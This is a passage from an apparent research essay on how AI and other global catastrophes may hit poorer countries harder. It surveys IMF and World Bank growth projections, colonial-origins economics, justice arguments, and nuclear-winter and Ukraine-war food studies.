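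The result depends on robots being close substitutes for workers. If σ were 1 in the function above, robots would earn the same share of income in both countries, and better robots would raise both countries' output by the same percentage. If σ were below 1, the developing country would gain proportionally more. A developing country could avoid falling behind by raising its total factor productivity, which would attract robots and investment.

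### The IMF's projections

The most detailed projections come from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF working paper. They divided the world into regions and gave each a productivity gain from AI, which they calculated by adjusting an estimate for a benchmark country. The size of the gain depends on job exposure, on preparedness (an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and on access to chips, data and other AI technology:

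regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × job exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

They then simulated how these gains would affect investment, trade and output. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | High productivity gains | Low productivity gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
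| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

In the model by Cerutti and colleagues, every region gains from AI, but the American gain is twice that of low-income countries. They also tested a scenario in which export controls or other restrictions halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. GDP in those countries would be about one percentage point lower after ten years than with full access, and the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. In another scenario, emerging and low-income countries became as well prepared for AI as the best performers in their own groups.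 The gap narrowed, but most of it remained, partly because a country with many farmers and few office workers has less work for AI to improve.

These results are less independent evidence of a widening gap than they seem, because the model's formula assigns smaller gains to regions with lower preparedness and job exposure. The model also leaves out the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz fear most. It has no foreign ownership, so no profits flow to AI companies abroad, and it doesn't represent AI replacing workers. The projected divergence is small. If American GDP rises by 5.4% and low-income countries' GDP by 2.7%, the ratio between them grows by less than 3% over a decade.

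Newer work puts more weight on preparedness. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (BIS, 2026), a bulletin from the central banks' international organisation, also finds that advanced economies are better placed in the near term, but that emerging ones differ widely. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) focuses on countries whose workers' education and skills fall below a certain threshold. It recommends making AI cheaper to learn and use, since access alone may not be enough. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) also considers inequality and finds that redistribution can help, although the trade-offs depend on a government's finances and the age of its population.

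Evidence from actual growth is still limited. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a BIS working paper, compares the exposure of industries' jobs to AI and countries' preparedness for it with changes in output between 2022 and 2023, a period that covers little more than the first year after ChatGPT's release.

### Why the World Bank's worst case is still a gain

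Gill writes in his foreword to the World Bank's 2026 report that even the worst-case estimates would lift developing economies' potential growth above its average in the first half of the 2020s. Potential growth is the fastest rate that an economy can sustain without rising inflation. The foreword gives no figure for the worst case, but the report gives these annual averages for the 2020s:

| | Without AI | Most optimistic AI scenario |
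|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |

In the least optimistic scenario, growth in advanced economies rises only to 1.3%.

Even the worst case is a gain because the method cannot show AI making a country poorer. As the World Bank's June 2026 growth outlook explains, the scenarios start from a forecast without AI and add an increase in productivity, which passes directly into output. They leave out cross-border effects, the time firms take to adopt AI and adjustments in the labour market. The June scenarios also assume the same productivity gain for rich and poor countries, which the outlook calls especially optimistic for developing economies. The later report gives developing economies smaller gains and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to lower adoption of AI and one-third to lower exposure of jobs to AI.

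Potential growth also measures what a country can produce, not what its products will buy. The imaginary call-centre country could answer as many calls after the price halved as before, so its potential output would be unchanged while its people became poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz are concerned with this loss, which the World Bank's scenarios don't measure, so the scenarios don't contradict their argument.

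The World Bank and the IMF both project that developing countries will gain from AI but advanced economies will gain more, so their projections are closer than their tone suggests. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for its report, the World Bank warns that AI could widen gaps between countries without deliberate action. According to the report, this is highly probable. In its most likely scenario, the gap in the share of people who use AI between high-income countries and low- and middle-income countries grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035.

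Convergence would slow the most in the Bank's most optimistic AI scenario. Without AI, developing economies' total output would rise by about 33% relative to that of advanced economies over ten years. In this scenario, it would rise by only 13%. People in developing countries would still be richer than without AI, but output per person would catch up even more slowly than total output, because their populations are growing faster.

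The size of the benefit is very uncertain even for the United States. Cerutti and colleagues compare two studies that used the same framework. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate was 6.8%. They used different figures for how many tasks AI would affect and how much money it would save on each.

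### If AI can do nearly all work

Most of these projections treat AI as a tool that improves part of the economy. If AI could do nearly all work, some of their reassuring assumptions would no longer hold. In a World Bank scenario, AI spreads to manual work and three-quarters of occupations are exposed to it by 2035. More than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would then be exposed, so having many farmers and factory workers would no longer protect a country from disruption.

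Korinek and Stiglitz consider the extreme case in which machines can replace workers completely. Nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that did the same job, so wages would fall as machines became cheaper. In the long run, the gains from higher productivity would go to the owners of natural resources. Zambia might then do better than the Philippines, if Zambians received the profits from their copper.

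The model by Alonso and colleagues would produce an even sharper divide, judging by the simple function above. Once robots did almost everything, a shortage of workers would no longer reduce the return on further investment. If one country remained more productive, investors would have little reason to put their money anywhere else. In practice, land, energy and political risk would limit this concentration of investment. AI might also reduce the productivity gap, since part of it comes from a lack of expertise that AI could supply. A country with unreliable courts or electricity would benefit less from that expertise.

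If AI could do all jobs everywhere, countries would no longer differ in job exposure, and only preparedness and access would separate their gains in the formula that Cerutti and colleagues use. Low-income countries score less than half as high as the United States on preparedness, so they would still gain less than half as much. But Cerutti and colleagues designed the model for modest productivity gains, and a world without paid work is far outside its range.

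### Slow harm or catastrophe

In the IMF and World Bank projections, lost convergence is a slow harm rather than a catastrophe, because developing countries miss some of the benefits of AI but their incomes don't fall. Even the losses from restricted access to AI would be well below the $10 trillion marker for a global catastrophe. The countries affected produce a little under a quarter of world output, so if their GDP gradually fell one percentage point behind, the total loss over ten years would be about $1.5 trillion, in forgone income rather than damage from an event.

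A terms-of-trade collapse would be more serious. The imaginary call-centre country loses 5% of GDP, which meets Ireri and colleagues' proposed economic threshold for a severe AI risk. They also require the harm to be sudden, so the same loss would count if the price halved within months but not if it fell over fifteen years. If all the countries in the restricted-access scenario lost 5% of their GDP every year, their combined losses would pass $10 trillion in about eight years, without any single event that people would recognise as a disaster.

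Korinek and Stiglitz describe one outcome that would be catastrophic. In a country that exports textiles and whose people already live close to subsistence, a lasting fall in the price of labour could push unskilled workers' incomes below what they need to survive. Korinek and Stiglitz see a risk that developing countries could return to the conditions of most of human history, when most people lived at subsistence level. That would require AI to replace labour on a very large scale, other countries to keep the gains, and displaced workers to have no other way to earn a living. It could happen gradually, which would give governments time to respond but could also make it easier for rich countries to ignore.

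## Historical evidence on colonial rule and present vulnerability

The economic models explain how AI could leave poorer countries further behind, but not why those countries are poorer. Singh and Vale attribute this to colonial rule, which they think left many societies without the safety nets and institutions to absorb disruption from AI. This claim about causes is separate from any claim about what is owed. Colonial rule could have made a country poor even if nobody alive today owes it compensation, and a rich country could have a duty to help a poor one that it never ruled.

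Because nobody can observe Nigeria or Peru without its colonial past, economists compare places that suffered harsher and milder colonial treatment and check whether they still differ. The best-known studies measure income, health or roads, not vulnerability to AI. Income is still relevant because a poor state has less to spend on hospitals, backup systems and relief.

### Settler deaths and colonial institutions

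The most influential study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001), contrasts two kinds of colony. In the Belgian Congo, the state existed mainly to transfer resources to Belgium, and it gave little protection to private property. In Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, Europeans settled in large numbers and demanded the rights they had at home. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that disease helped to determine which kind a colony became, and that its institutions then outlasted independence. In 1792–93, 72% of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in their first year. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a destination for convicts because too many would die there, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

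Comparing rich and poor countries can't show that good institutions make countries rich, because rich countries can also afford better courts. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that affected a country's institutions but had no other influence on its present income. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Malaria and yellow fever caused most European deaths in the colonies, but local adults had usually acquired some immunity to them. In Bengal and Madras, 70 to 170 of every thousand British troops died each year, compared with 11 to 13 of every thousand local troops.

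Across 64 former colonies, settler mortality accounted for 27% of the variation in a modern index of how safe private investments are from government seizure. Nigeria scored 5.6 out of 10 on the index and Chile 7.8. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could, in the long run, increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. Once they took institutions into account, African countries were no poorer than others. In the working-paper version, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

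All 64 countries had been colonies, so the study compares types of colonial rule. It can't show whether Nigeria would be richer if Europeans had never ruled it. The instrument may also have affected present income through education as well as institutions. Edward Glaeser and other economists argued in 2004 that settlers brought their education and skills as well as their laws. If so, the study attributes some of the effect of schooling to institutions.

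Albouy's (2012) comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* questioned the paper's death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had filled in the other 36 from places they judged similar, and gave Angola and Uganda a rate from French campaigns in western Mali, thousands of kilometres away. For Mali, they took a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of an expedition in two months and multiplied that share by six to get an annual rate of 2,940 deaths per thousand men.

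Albouy also objected that the rates were not comparable. Soldiers on campaign die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks, because they have worse water, food and shelter. The rates for the United States and Canada came from barracks, while those for countries that are now poor more often came from campaigns, and this difference favoured the theory. When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates and controlled for the source of the others, the relationship between settler deaths and institutions virtually disappeared.

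Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of the sample, including all of Latin America, despite plenty of evidence on European mortality there. They called his classification of campaigns inconsistent and said that modest corrections undermined his results. They also said that limiting the influence of extreme values strengthened their findings. That answers the concern about a figure like Mali's, but some countries still have no mortality measurements of their own. The theory remains plausible, but the sevenfold estimate is too fragile to rely on.

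### Slave exports and forced labour

Nunn (2008) studies an older form of extraction in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million enslaved people across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Nunn estimated how many came from each of 52 present-day African countries, using shipping records to identify the ports of departure. Plantation inventories, baptism registers and similar documents often named a person's ethnic group, so he could trace captives from the coast to inland countries.

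Countries that lost more people to the slave trade, relative to their land area, are poorer today. For a country with an average income of $1,249 per person, slave exports one standard deviation lower go with an income of $1,864, about 50% more. Nunn found that slavers tended to take people from places that were more prosperous at the time, which is evidence against earlier poverty as the explanation. The most densely populated areas in 1400 tended to export the most slaves, partly because European traders needed partners with markets and a working government. The Portuguese bought few slaves in Gabon, where the inhabitants resisted them violently.

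Nunn used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, such as Brazil and the Caribbean islands, as his instrument. Planters had chosen those places because sugar and tobacco grew well there, so the location of demand should be unrelated to how prosperous different parts of Africa were. This method produced a larger estimate of the damage. But with controls for geography, the instrument became so weak that one of his four confidence intervals had no limit in either direction.

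Nunn thinks that slave raids destroyed states and divided peoples. Villagers needed weapons to defend themselves and could get them by selling captives, so communities that might have joined together attacked each other instead. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that traders were kidnapping even members of his own family. This political damage is closer to the idea of vulnerability than income is, because Abungu and colleagues expect AI to aggravate recurring conflict and weak institutions. But the slave trades were distinct from colonial rule, which lasted only about 75 years in most of Africa, and three of the four trades were much older than the European one.

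*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) makes the most precise comparison. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities on the other side of a boundary sent nobody. Dell compared present-day districts on either side of a stretch of the boundary where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar. Tax records from just before 1573 show no difference between the two sides there.

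Households in the districts that had supplied miners now consume about 25% less, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common. These districts also have worse road connections and more subsistence farmers. Dell argues that large landowners protected other districts from these outcomes. The Spanish kept big estates out of the districts that supplied miners to avoid competing with landowners for workers. Elsewhere, landowners had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads that small farmers still use.

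Dell's evidence that a colonial policy did lasting harm is strong, but the policy affected only one region. Spain ruled both sides of the boundary, so the 25% gap measures the effect of forced mining labour, not of colonialism as a whole.

### Whether neighbouring places are separate evidence

Places near each other tend to be alike, which is a problem for this whole field. Suppose a researcher surveys fifty villages in a rich valley with old churches and fifty in a poor valley without any. A standard statistical test treats them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence that churches go with wealth, but there are only two valleys, and they could differ in wealth for many other reasons.

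In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examined how standard statistical tests perform when nearby points resemble each other, using artificial data in which the variables had no real connection. The tests could be wrong about statistical significance by several orders of magnitude. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three simple checks to 25 studies from leading journals that linked modern outcomes to the distant past. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

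Later versions of the test were no more favorable. Kelly (2021) found that few of twenty such studies did substantially better than random noise with the same spatial pattern. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a revised *Standard Errors of Persistence*, added a placebo test that replaces the historical cause with such noise. In slides for *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly says he isn't trying to disprove anyone's results and thinks most of the historical scholarship is good. A result that loses significance may still be true, but the data then provide little evidence for it.

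The objection is a particular problem for Nunn's instrument, because distance to the Caribbean changes smoothly across Africa, as do rainfall, disease and many other things that affect income. Nunn controlled for climate and location, but a sample of 52 countries limits the number of controls he could use. The objection is weaker against Dell, who compared neighbours across a boundary and allowed for gradual geographic trends, although districts on one side might still share some unmeasured advantage.

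### Britain, India and the colonies that grew rich

Gill, warning for the World Bank about adopting technology late, writes that Britain's income per person rose from about four times India's at the start of the Industrial Revolution to ten times by 2000. By these figures, the gap was already large before Britain ruled much of India. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the ratio at about 11 in 1950, three years after India's independence. The gap therefore widened under British rule but did not widen further between 1950 and 2000.

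That timing seems to implicate colonial policy, which Indian nationalists were already blaming in the nineteenth century. Dadabhai Naoroji argued that Britain was draining India's wealth through taxes that it spent abroad. The colonial government also gave Indian textile makers little protection against British factories. Modern research supports part of this criticism. Lakshmi Iyer compared areas that Britain governed directly with areas it left to Indian princes. To estimate the effect of direct rule, she used a British policy of annexing some states whose rulers died without a natural heir. After independence, the directly ruled areas had fewer schools, health centres and roads.

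Other historians give colonial policy a smaller role. Stephen Broadberry, Johann Custodis and Bishnupriya Gupta estimate that Indian incomes had been falling behind British ones since the seventeenth century. Tirthankar Roy emphasizes poor soils and scarce water, and argues that open trade under the British helped Indian commerce while agriculture stagnated. In Maddison's figures, Indian incomes rose slightly between 1820 and 1950, so the gap widened mostly because of growth in Britain. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an independent India would have industrialised. Japan industrialised as an independent country, while China, which foreign powers dominated but never fully colonised, was poorer than India in 1950.

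Why Indian industry failed to develop affects what the precedent implies for AI. If colonial rule held it back, today's independent governments are freer to avoid the same outcome. Robert Allen argues that machines paid for themselves in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap, and would not have done so in India, where wages were low. This explanation would carry over more directly to AI, because political independence would not protect a country from the effect of low wages. The IMF model by Alonso and colleagues contains the same mechanism, with robots going where labour is expensive.

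Several former colonies have become rich. Singapore now has a higher income per person than Britain, and South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, are among the world's leading makers of computer chips. Botswana was very poor at independence in 1966 and then grew faster than almost any other country for decades. Nepal was never a colony but remains poor. Hong Kong also fits poorly with the theory about settler deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues gave it a low rate of 14.9 deaths per thousand, which Albouy traced to a British force fighting near Beijing. British soldiers in Hong Kong itself died at a rate of 285 per thousand in the 1840s.

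These cases show that colonial rule doesn't condemn a country to poverty, though it may still make poverty more likely. They also show a problem with the term "Global South". Writers tend to stop applying it to former colonies that grow rich, as Abungu and colleagues did with Singapore in 2024. This is partly why the countries still included are mostly poor former colonies.

The wealth of the United States and Australia is poor evidence of how colonised people fared, because settlers displaced or killed many of the original inhabitants. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) notes that many indigenous groups have already suffered the mass death, displacement and cultural destruction that people fear for humanity. He calls settler colonialism an existential risk to those communities, but in his own argument he uses the term only for threats to the human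 species.

### The argument that catastrophic risk is a question of justice

Jones (2023) argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that researchers misunderstand global catastrophic risks when they ignore global justice. Early work focused on individuals who might cause a disaster by mistake or on purpose. Later work added institutions and systems, but Jones thinks it still tended to overlook who creates a danger and who suffers from it.

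Her example is climate change. The United States produced about 25% of global carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom together produced another 22%. China produced 12.7%, while India, Africa and South America produced about 3% each. Per person alive today, the United States has therefore emitted roughly thirty times as much as Africa. The richest 10% of the world's population caused 52% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half caused 7%.

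Jones criticizes writers who describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices, because this hides these differences. She traces the pattern to centuries in which empires moved wealth from South to North, and to economic rules that kept it moving after independence. By one estimate she cites, sub-Saharan Africa received just over $160 billion in loans, aid and investment in 2015 but lost at least $203 billion, partly through tax avoidance, debt repayments and profits that foreign companies took home. Such losses leave governments with less money to prepare for any disaster, including one caused by AI. However, adding up loans and profits doesn't show what the region would have had without the investment.

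She also argues on practical grounds that rich countries treated fairness as an obstacle to cutting emissions and poorer countries refused limits on those terms, which contributed to thirty years of disagreement. McLaughlin notes that Toby Ord takes nearly the opposite view and warns that making humanity's survival one side's cause in a political dispute would be a disaster. Both could be right about different audiences, since a campaign that blames rich countries may lose support there, but poorer countries may never sign a treaty that ignores blame.

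Jones shows convincingly that a description of climate change is incomplete without the distribution of emissions. Her broader claim about catastrophic risks is less well supported, and she calls for more research on AI and other dangers. Justice has little bearing on the physics of an asteroid impact, though it affects who would have shelter and food afterwards. It is well known that a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so the mistake she finds in writing about climate is harder to make about AI.

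### Colonial patterns in the AI industry

Colonial history might also affect poorer countries through the way companies develop AI. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, make this argument in *Decolonial AI*. They use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast formal colonial rule. Territorial empires took land and labour and controlled social institutions. They see a similar pattern when algorithms reproduce discrimination, when companies profit from vulnerable people, and when rules made by a powerful minority take assets or rights away from everyone else.

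Mohamed and colleagues give data labour as one example. AI systems learn from text and images that people have labelled, often for low pay and in countries with limited labour laws. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to make its systems safer. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that such work can also bring economic development and flexible hours. Unlike conscripts in Peru's mines, Kenyan data workers can resign.

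Mineral extraction is equally well documented. The Democratic Republic of Congo, formerly the Belgian Congo, mines well over half of the world's cobalt. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and portable devices, so AI is responsible for only a small part of the demand. Foreign demand for a country's minerals also doesn't always keep it poor. The World Bank classifies Chile, a major source of lithium, as a high-income country.

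Another example is companies testing products where the law is weak. Mohamed and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in Britain and the United States. It chose those countries partly for their weak data protection laws. That order of events is right only for Nigeria, because the company had already worked on the 2016 American election before the Kenyan vote. Mohamed and colleagues also describe software that directed police surveillance in New Orleans and a child welfare algorithm that initially targeted Māori families in New Zealand. Both cases happened in rich countries, which suggests that the pattern depends on a group's lack of power as well as on the country it lives in.

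The analogy between data and colonised land is imperfect. When a company copies someone's data, that person still has it, whereas a family that lost its farm to a settler could no longer grow food there. The person may instead lose privacy or bargaining power, which calls for a different remedy. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into powerful centres and dependent edges can oversimplify people's lives.

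Low wages and weak laws are also common in poor countries that were never colonies. To test whether colonial history itself matters, a researcher could compare how AI companies treat Nepal, which was never colonised, with how they treat equally poor former colonies. If there were no difference, poverty and weak regulation would explain the companies' behaviour, though colonial rule might still explain the poverty in many places. Language is one direct link to colonial rule. Call centres and data firms hire in Kenya and the Philippines partly because British and American rule left many people there speaking English.

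### From history to duty

Even a proven historical cause would not settle who should pay. Spain forced Peruvians into the mines, but Dell also describes how the Peruvian government later abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable land titles. Europeans created the demand for the Atlantic slave trade, and some African rulers supplied the captives. Several parties share responsibility for the damage in each case, and most of the people involved are long dead.

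The simplest argument for reparations, that colonialism was theft and the thief should return the goods, is harder to defend after several generations. Without colonialism, different people would have met and had different children, so most of today's claimants would never have been born, and it is hard to say how much better off they would have been. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has also argued that changing circumstances can supersede an old injustice, so that returning what was taken centuries ago might now be unjust to others.

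Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò avoids much of this difficulty in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), because his argument doesn't require calculating what Ghana's income would be if the slave trade had never happened. He argues that slavery and colonialism built a worldwide system that still advantages some people and disadvantages others. Reparation, on his account, means building a just system to replace it, and those who inherited the advantages should bear more of the burden. Táíwò applies the argument to climate change, where formerly colonized places often have little protection from disasters.

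One objection is that colonial history seems irrelevant if the goal is a just distribution, since poor people in Nepal, which was never colonized, have as strong a claim as poor people in Ghana. Táíwò can answer that history explains how the present distribution arose and who benefited, which helps to identify who should pay. That answer is less useful for AI, because Portugal and Belgium had large empires but build little frontier AI, while the United States and China build most of it. The United States was a colony before it held colonies of its own, and China long suffered foreign domination.

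A different approach bases duties on the capacity to help instead of guilt for past harm. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance should do so. Someone who walks past a drowning child has a duty to help, regardless of who pushed the child in. On this view, Switzerland and Singapore should help poorer countries prepare for AI disasters even though neither ruled an empire. That duty does not depend on who is right in the dispute between Acemoglu and Albouy.

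Basing duty on capacity can be unfair to a country that grew rich through its own efforts, and it lets a country that caused the damage pay no more than one that didn't. It also makes help look like generosity, while many people in former colonies believe they are owed it. International climate law considers both responsibility and capacity, since the principle Jones describes refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities" and "respective capabilities".

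A third possible basis is responsibility for a hazard, as distinct from responsibility for a vulnerability. Jones's emissions figures show who caused the hazard of climate change, whereas the studies of colonial rule concern why some countries are easier to hurt. An AI developer in California did not weaken Kenya's health service. Yet in many legal systems, a person who wrongfully injures someone with an unusually fragile skull is liable for the full injury, whatever made the skull fragile. By the same reasoning, a developer whose negligence caused a disaster could not use Kenya's weak hospitals as an excuse. But the rule applies only to wrongful acts, and releasing a useful AI model with reasonable precautions may not be wrong, even if it does more damage in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

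## Evidence from other global catastrophes

The same AI failure might do more damage in Nairobi than in San Francisco, but no AI disaster has been large enough to test this. The closest evidence comes from simulations of nuclear war and the records of a food shock, a pandemic and a warming climate. An AI disaster could spread in ways that soot and viruses don't, but it would probably strain many of the same supply chains, hospitals and budgets.

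### Nuclear winter

Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people would starve. They used a chain of models, which Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* describes:

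1. They calculated the soot from six possible wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia.
2. They entered the soot into a climate model to see how the weather would change.
3. A land model gave the resulting harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in each country. The team also estimated changes in pasture and sea fishing.
4. They converted the harvests and catches into calories and worked out how many people each country could feed without international trade.

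In the last step, the researchers assumed that each country would give as many people as possible enough food to stay active, though underweight, and would give everyone else nothing. They calculated the death toll as the number of people who would receive no food.

Simulated nuclear wars between India and Pakistan produce between 5 million and 47 million tonnes of soot, and one between the United States and Russia produces 150 million, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. The world's calorie production falls by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to 50% with 47 million and by 90% with 150 million. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives estimated deaths of over 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia.

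Other researchers have used the same harvest estimates to study particular countries. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined the estimates for 37 million tonnes of soot with data on grain trade between countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) looked at New Zealand. The table lists results from these studies and from *Scientific American*.

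| Country | Effect on food | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Enough food even in the severe scenarios | Wheat grows fairly well in the cooler climate |
| France | Does relatively well after the smaller wars | It could keep the food it now exports |
| United Kingdom | A sharper fall than in India | High latitude, with a short growing season |
| India | Still grows more wheat than any other country | Low latitude |
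| United States, Norway, Mongolia | Lose up to 100% of wheat imports | Harvests fail in the main northern exporters |
| Türkiye, Egypt, Indonesia, China | Lose the most imported wheat by weight | They buy from Russia and Central Asia |
| New Zealand | Crops fall by 8% to 61% | The size of the loss depends on the amount of soot |

The worst crop losses would be in the North, because countries far from the Equator already have short growing seasons. Some hot countries would have better harvests. But the countries that lose their crops include the largest grain exporters, so hunger would spread to the countries that buy from them. Rutgers expects severe disruption in import-dependent parts of Africa and the Middle East. In *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people* (2022), Ryan Heneghan, one of Xia's co-authors, expects exporters to stop selling food abroad for several years.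 Heneghan also lists Europe among the regions where the end of trade would make shortages worse.

Import dependence doesn't follow the North-South divide. *The potential consequences of grain-trade disruption on food security* (Rahimi, Smerald and colleagues, 2023) describes how population growth made the Middle East and North Africa, a region that includes both Yemen and Qatar, heavily dependent on foreign grain. A ranking in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) puts Sudan, Nigeria and Ethiopia among the ten countries with the lowest imports relative to GDP, along with the United States and Russia. The ranking covers all imports, not just food, and a low figure isn't always a sign of strength. Sudan's imports equal only 1.1% of its GDP, but it has suffered famine during its civil war.

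New Zealand shows that a rich food exporter can be vulnerable too. Its food exports contain 3.9 times the calories its people eat. But its farms depend on imported diesel, fertilizer and machine parts, and its main food export is dairy, which requires large factories and daily milk collection. Wilson and colleagues calculated that New Zealand's present output of frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of feeding the population if a war ended trade but caused no nuclear winter. In the worst nuclear winter they considered, the shortfall would be 71%.

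*A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) examines a hypothetical war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot. Food reserves and trade could largely make up for the lost harvests in the first year. By the fifth year, supplies of maize and wheat would be down by more than 20% in 71 countries, home to 1.3 billion people. The losses would start in the United States, Europe and China and then spread to the Global South, especially to countries that were already short of food.

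These models leave out much of the effect of poverty. Xia's team assumed that trade would stop completely, while Jehn and colleagues assumed that a country whose harvest fell by 30% would cut its exports by 30%. Exporters would probably feed their own people first and sell the rest at very high prices. Japan and Egypt both import most of their wheat, but Japan could pay much more for it. Starvation might therefore follow the North-South divide more closely than the models suggest.

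### The dispute over soot

These results depend on soot reaching the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred small bombs, and found no nuclear winter in any of their simulations. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, the climate changed about as much as in earlier studies. When they simulated the fires themselves, the bombs produced 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it.

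The disagreement is therefore mostly about fires rather than climate models. Alan Robock, another of Xia's co-authors, objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and stopped the simulation too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the objection about fuel with new simulations that used more of it, and said the winds in their simulations were too weak to prevent a firestorm. They agreed that their treatment of clouds needed more work. A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found climate effects lasting about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in other work.

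The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not settle how severely nuclear war would cool the climate. The committee ran no models of its own and found the amount of soot and the height of the smoke highly uncertain. It warned that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the effects on society. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling and weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

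If Reisner's team is right, a war between India and Pakistan would devastate South Asia but probably not starve people in Egypt. Their simulation is much weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, which have far more and far larger weapons. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimated death tolls because it depends mainly on latitude and trade.

### The war in Ukraine

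Countries often lose a large part of a harvest without starving. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical country's worst year since 1961 cut its crop production by about 30%, but that worldwide falls of more than 5% were rare. A country with a bad harvest could usually buy from one with a good harvest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 threatened this trade because the two countries supplied nearly 12% of all traded calories, according to *Countries’ vulnerability to food supply disruptions caused by the Russia–Ukraine war*. Russia was also the largest exporter of fertilizer.

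Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Russia–Ukraine war disproportionately threatens the nutrition security of developing countries*, tried to predict the war's effect on hunger. Their model followed supply chains week by week through 113 countries, so it included indirect effects such as a flour mill running out of wheat. In the mildest of their 108 scenarios, the war lasted nine months, Ukraine lost 20% of its labour and transport capacity, and the countries that Russia calls "unfriendly" cut their exports to Russia by 20%. Even then, another 67 million people would be undernourished, 30% more than without the war.

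The share of people who were undernourished rose by 2.8 percentage points in low-income countries, from 15.6% to 18.3%, but by only 0.3 points in high-income countries. It rose by more than 5.5 points in Zimbabwe and Rwanda. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization had forecast that 11–19 million more people would go hungry, counting only lost exports from Russia and Ukraine.

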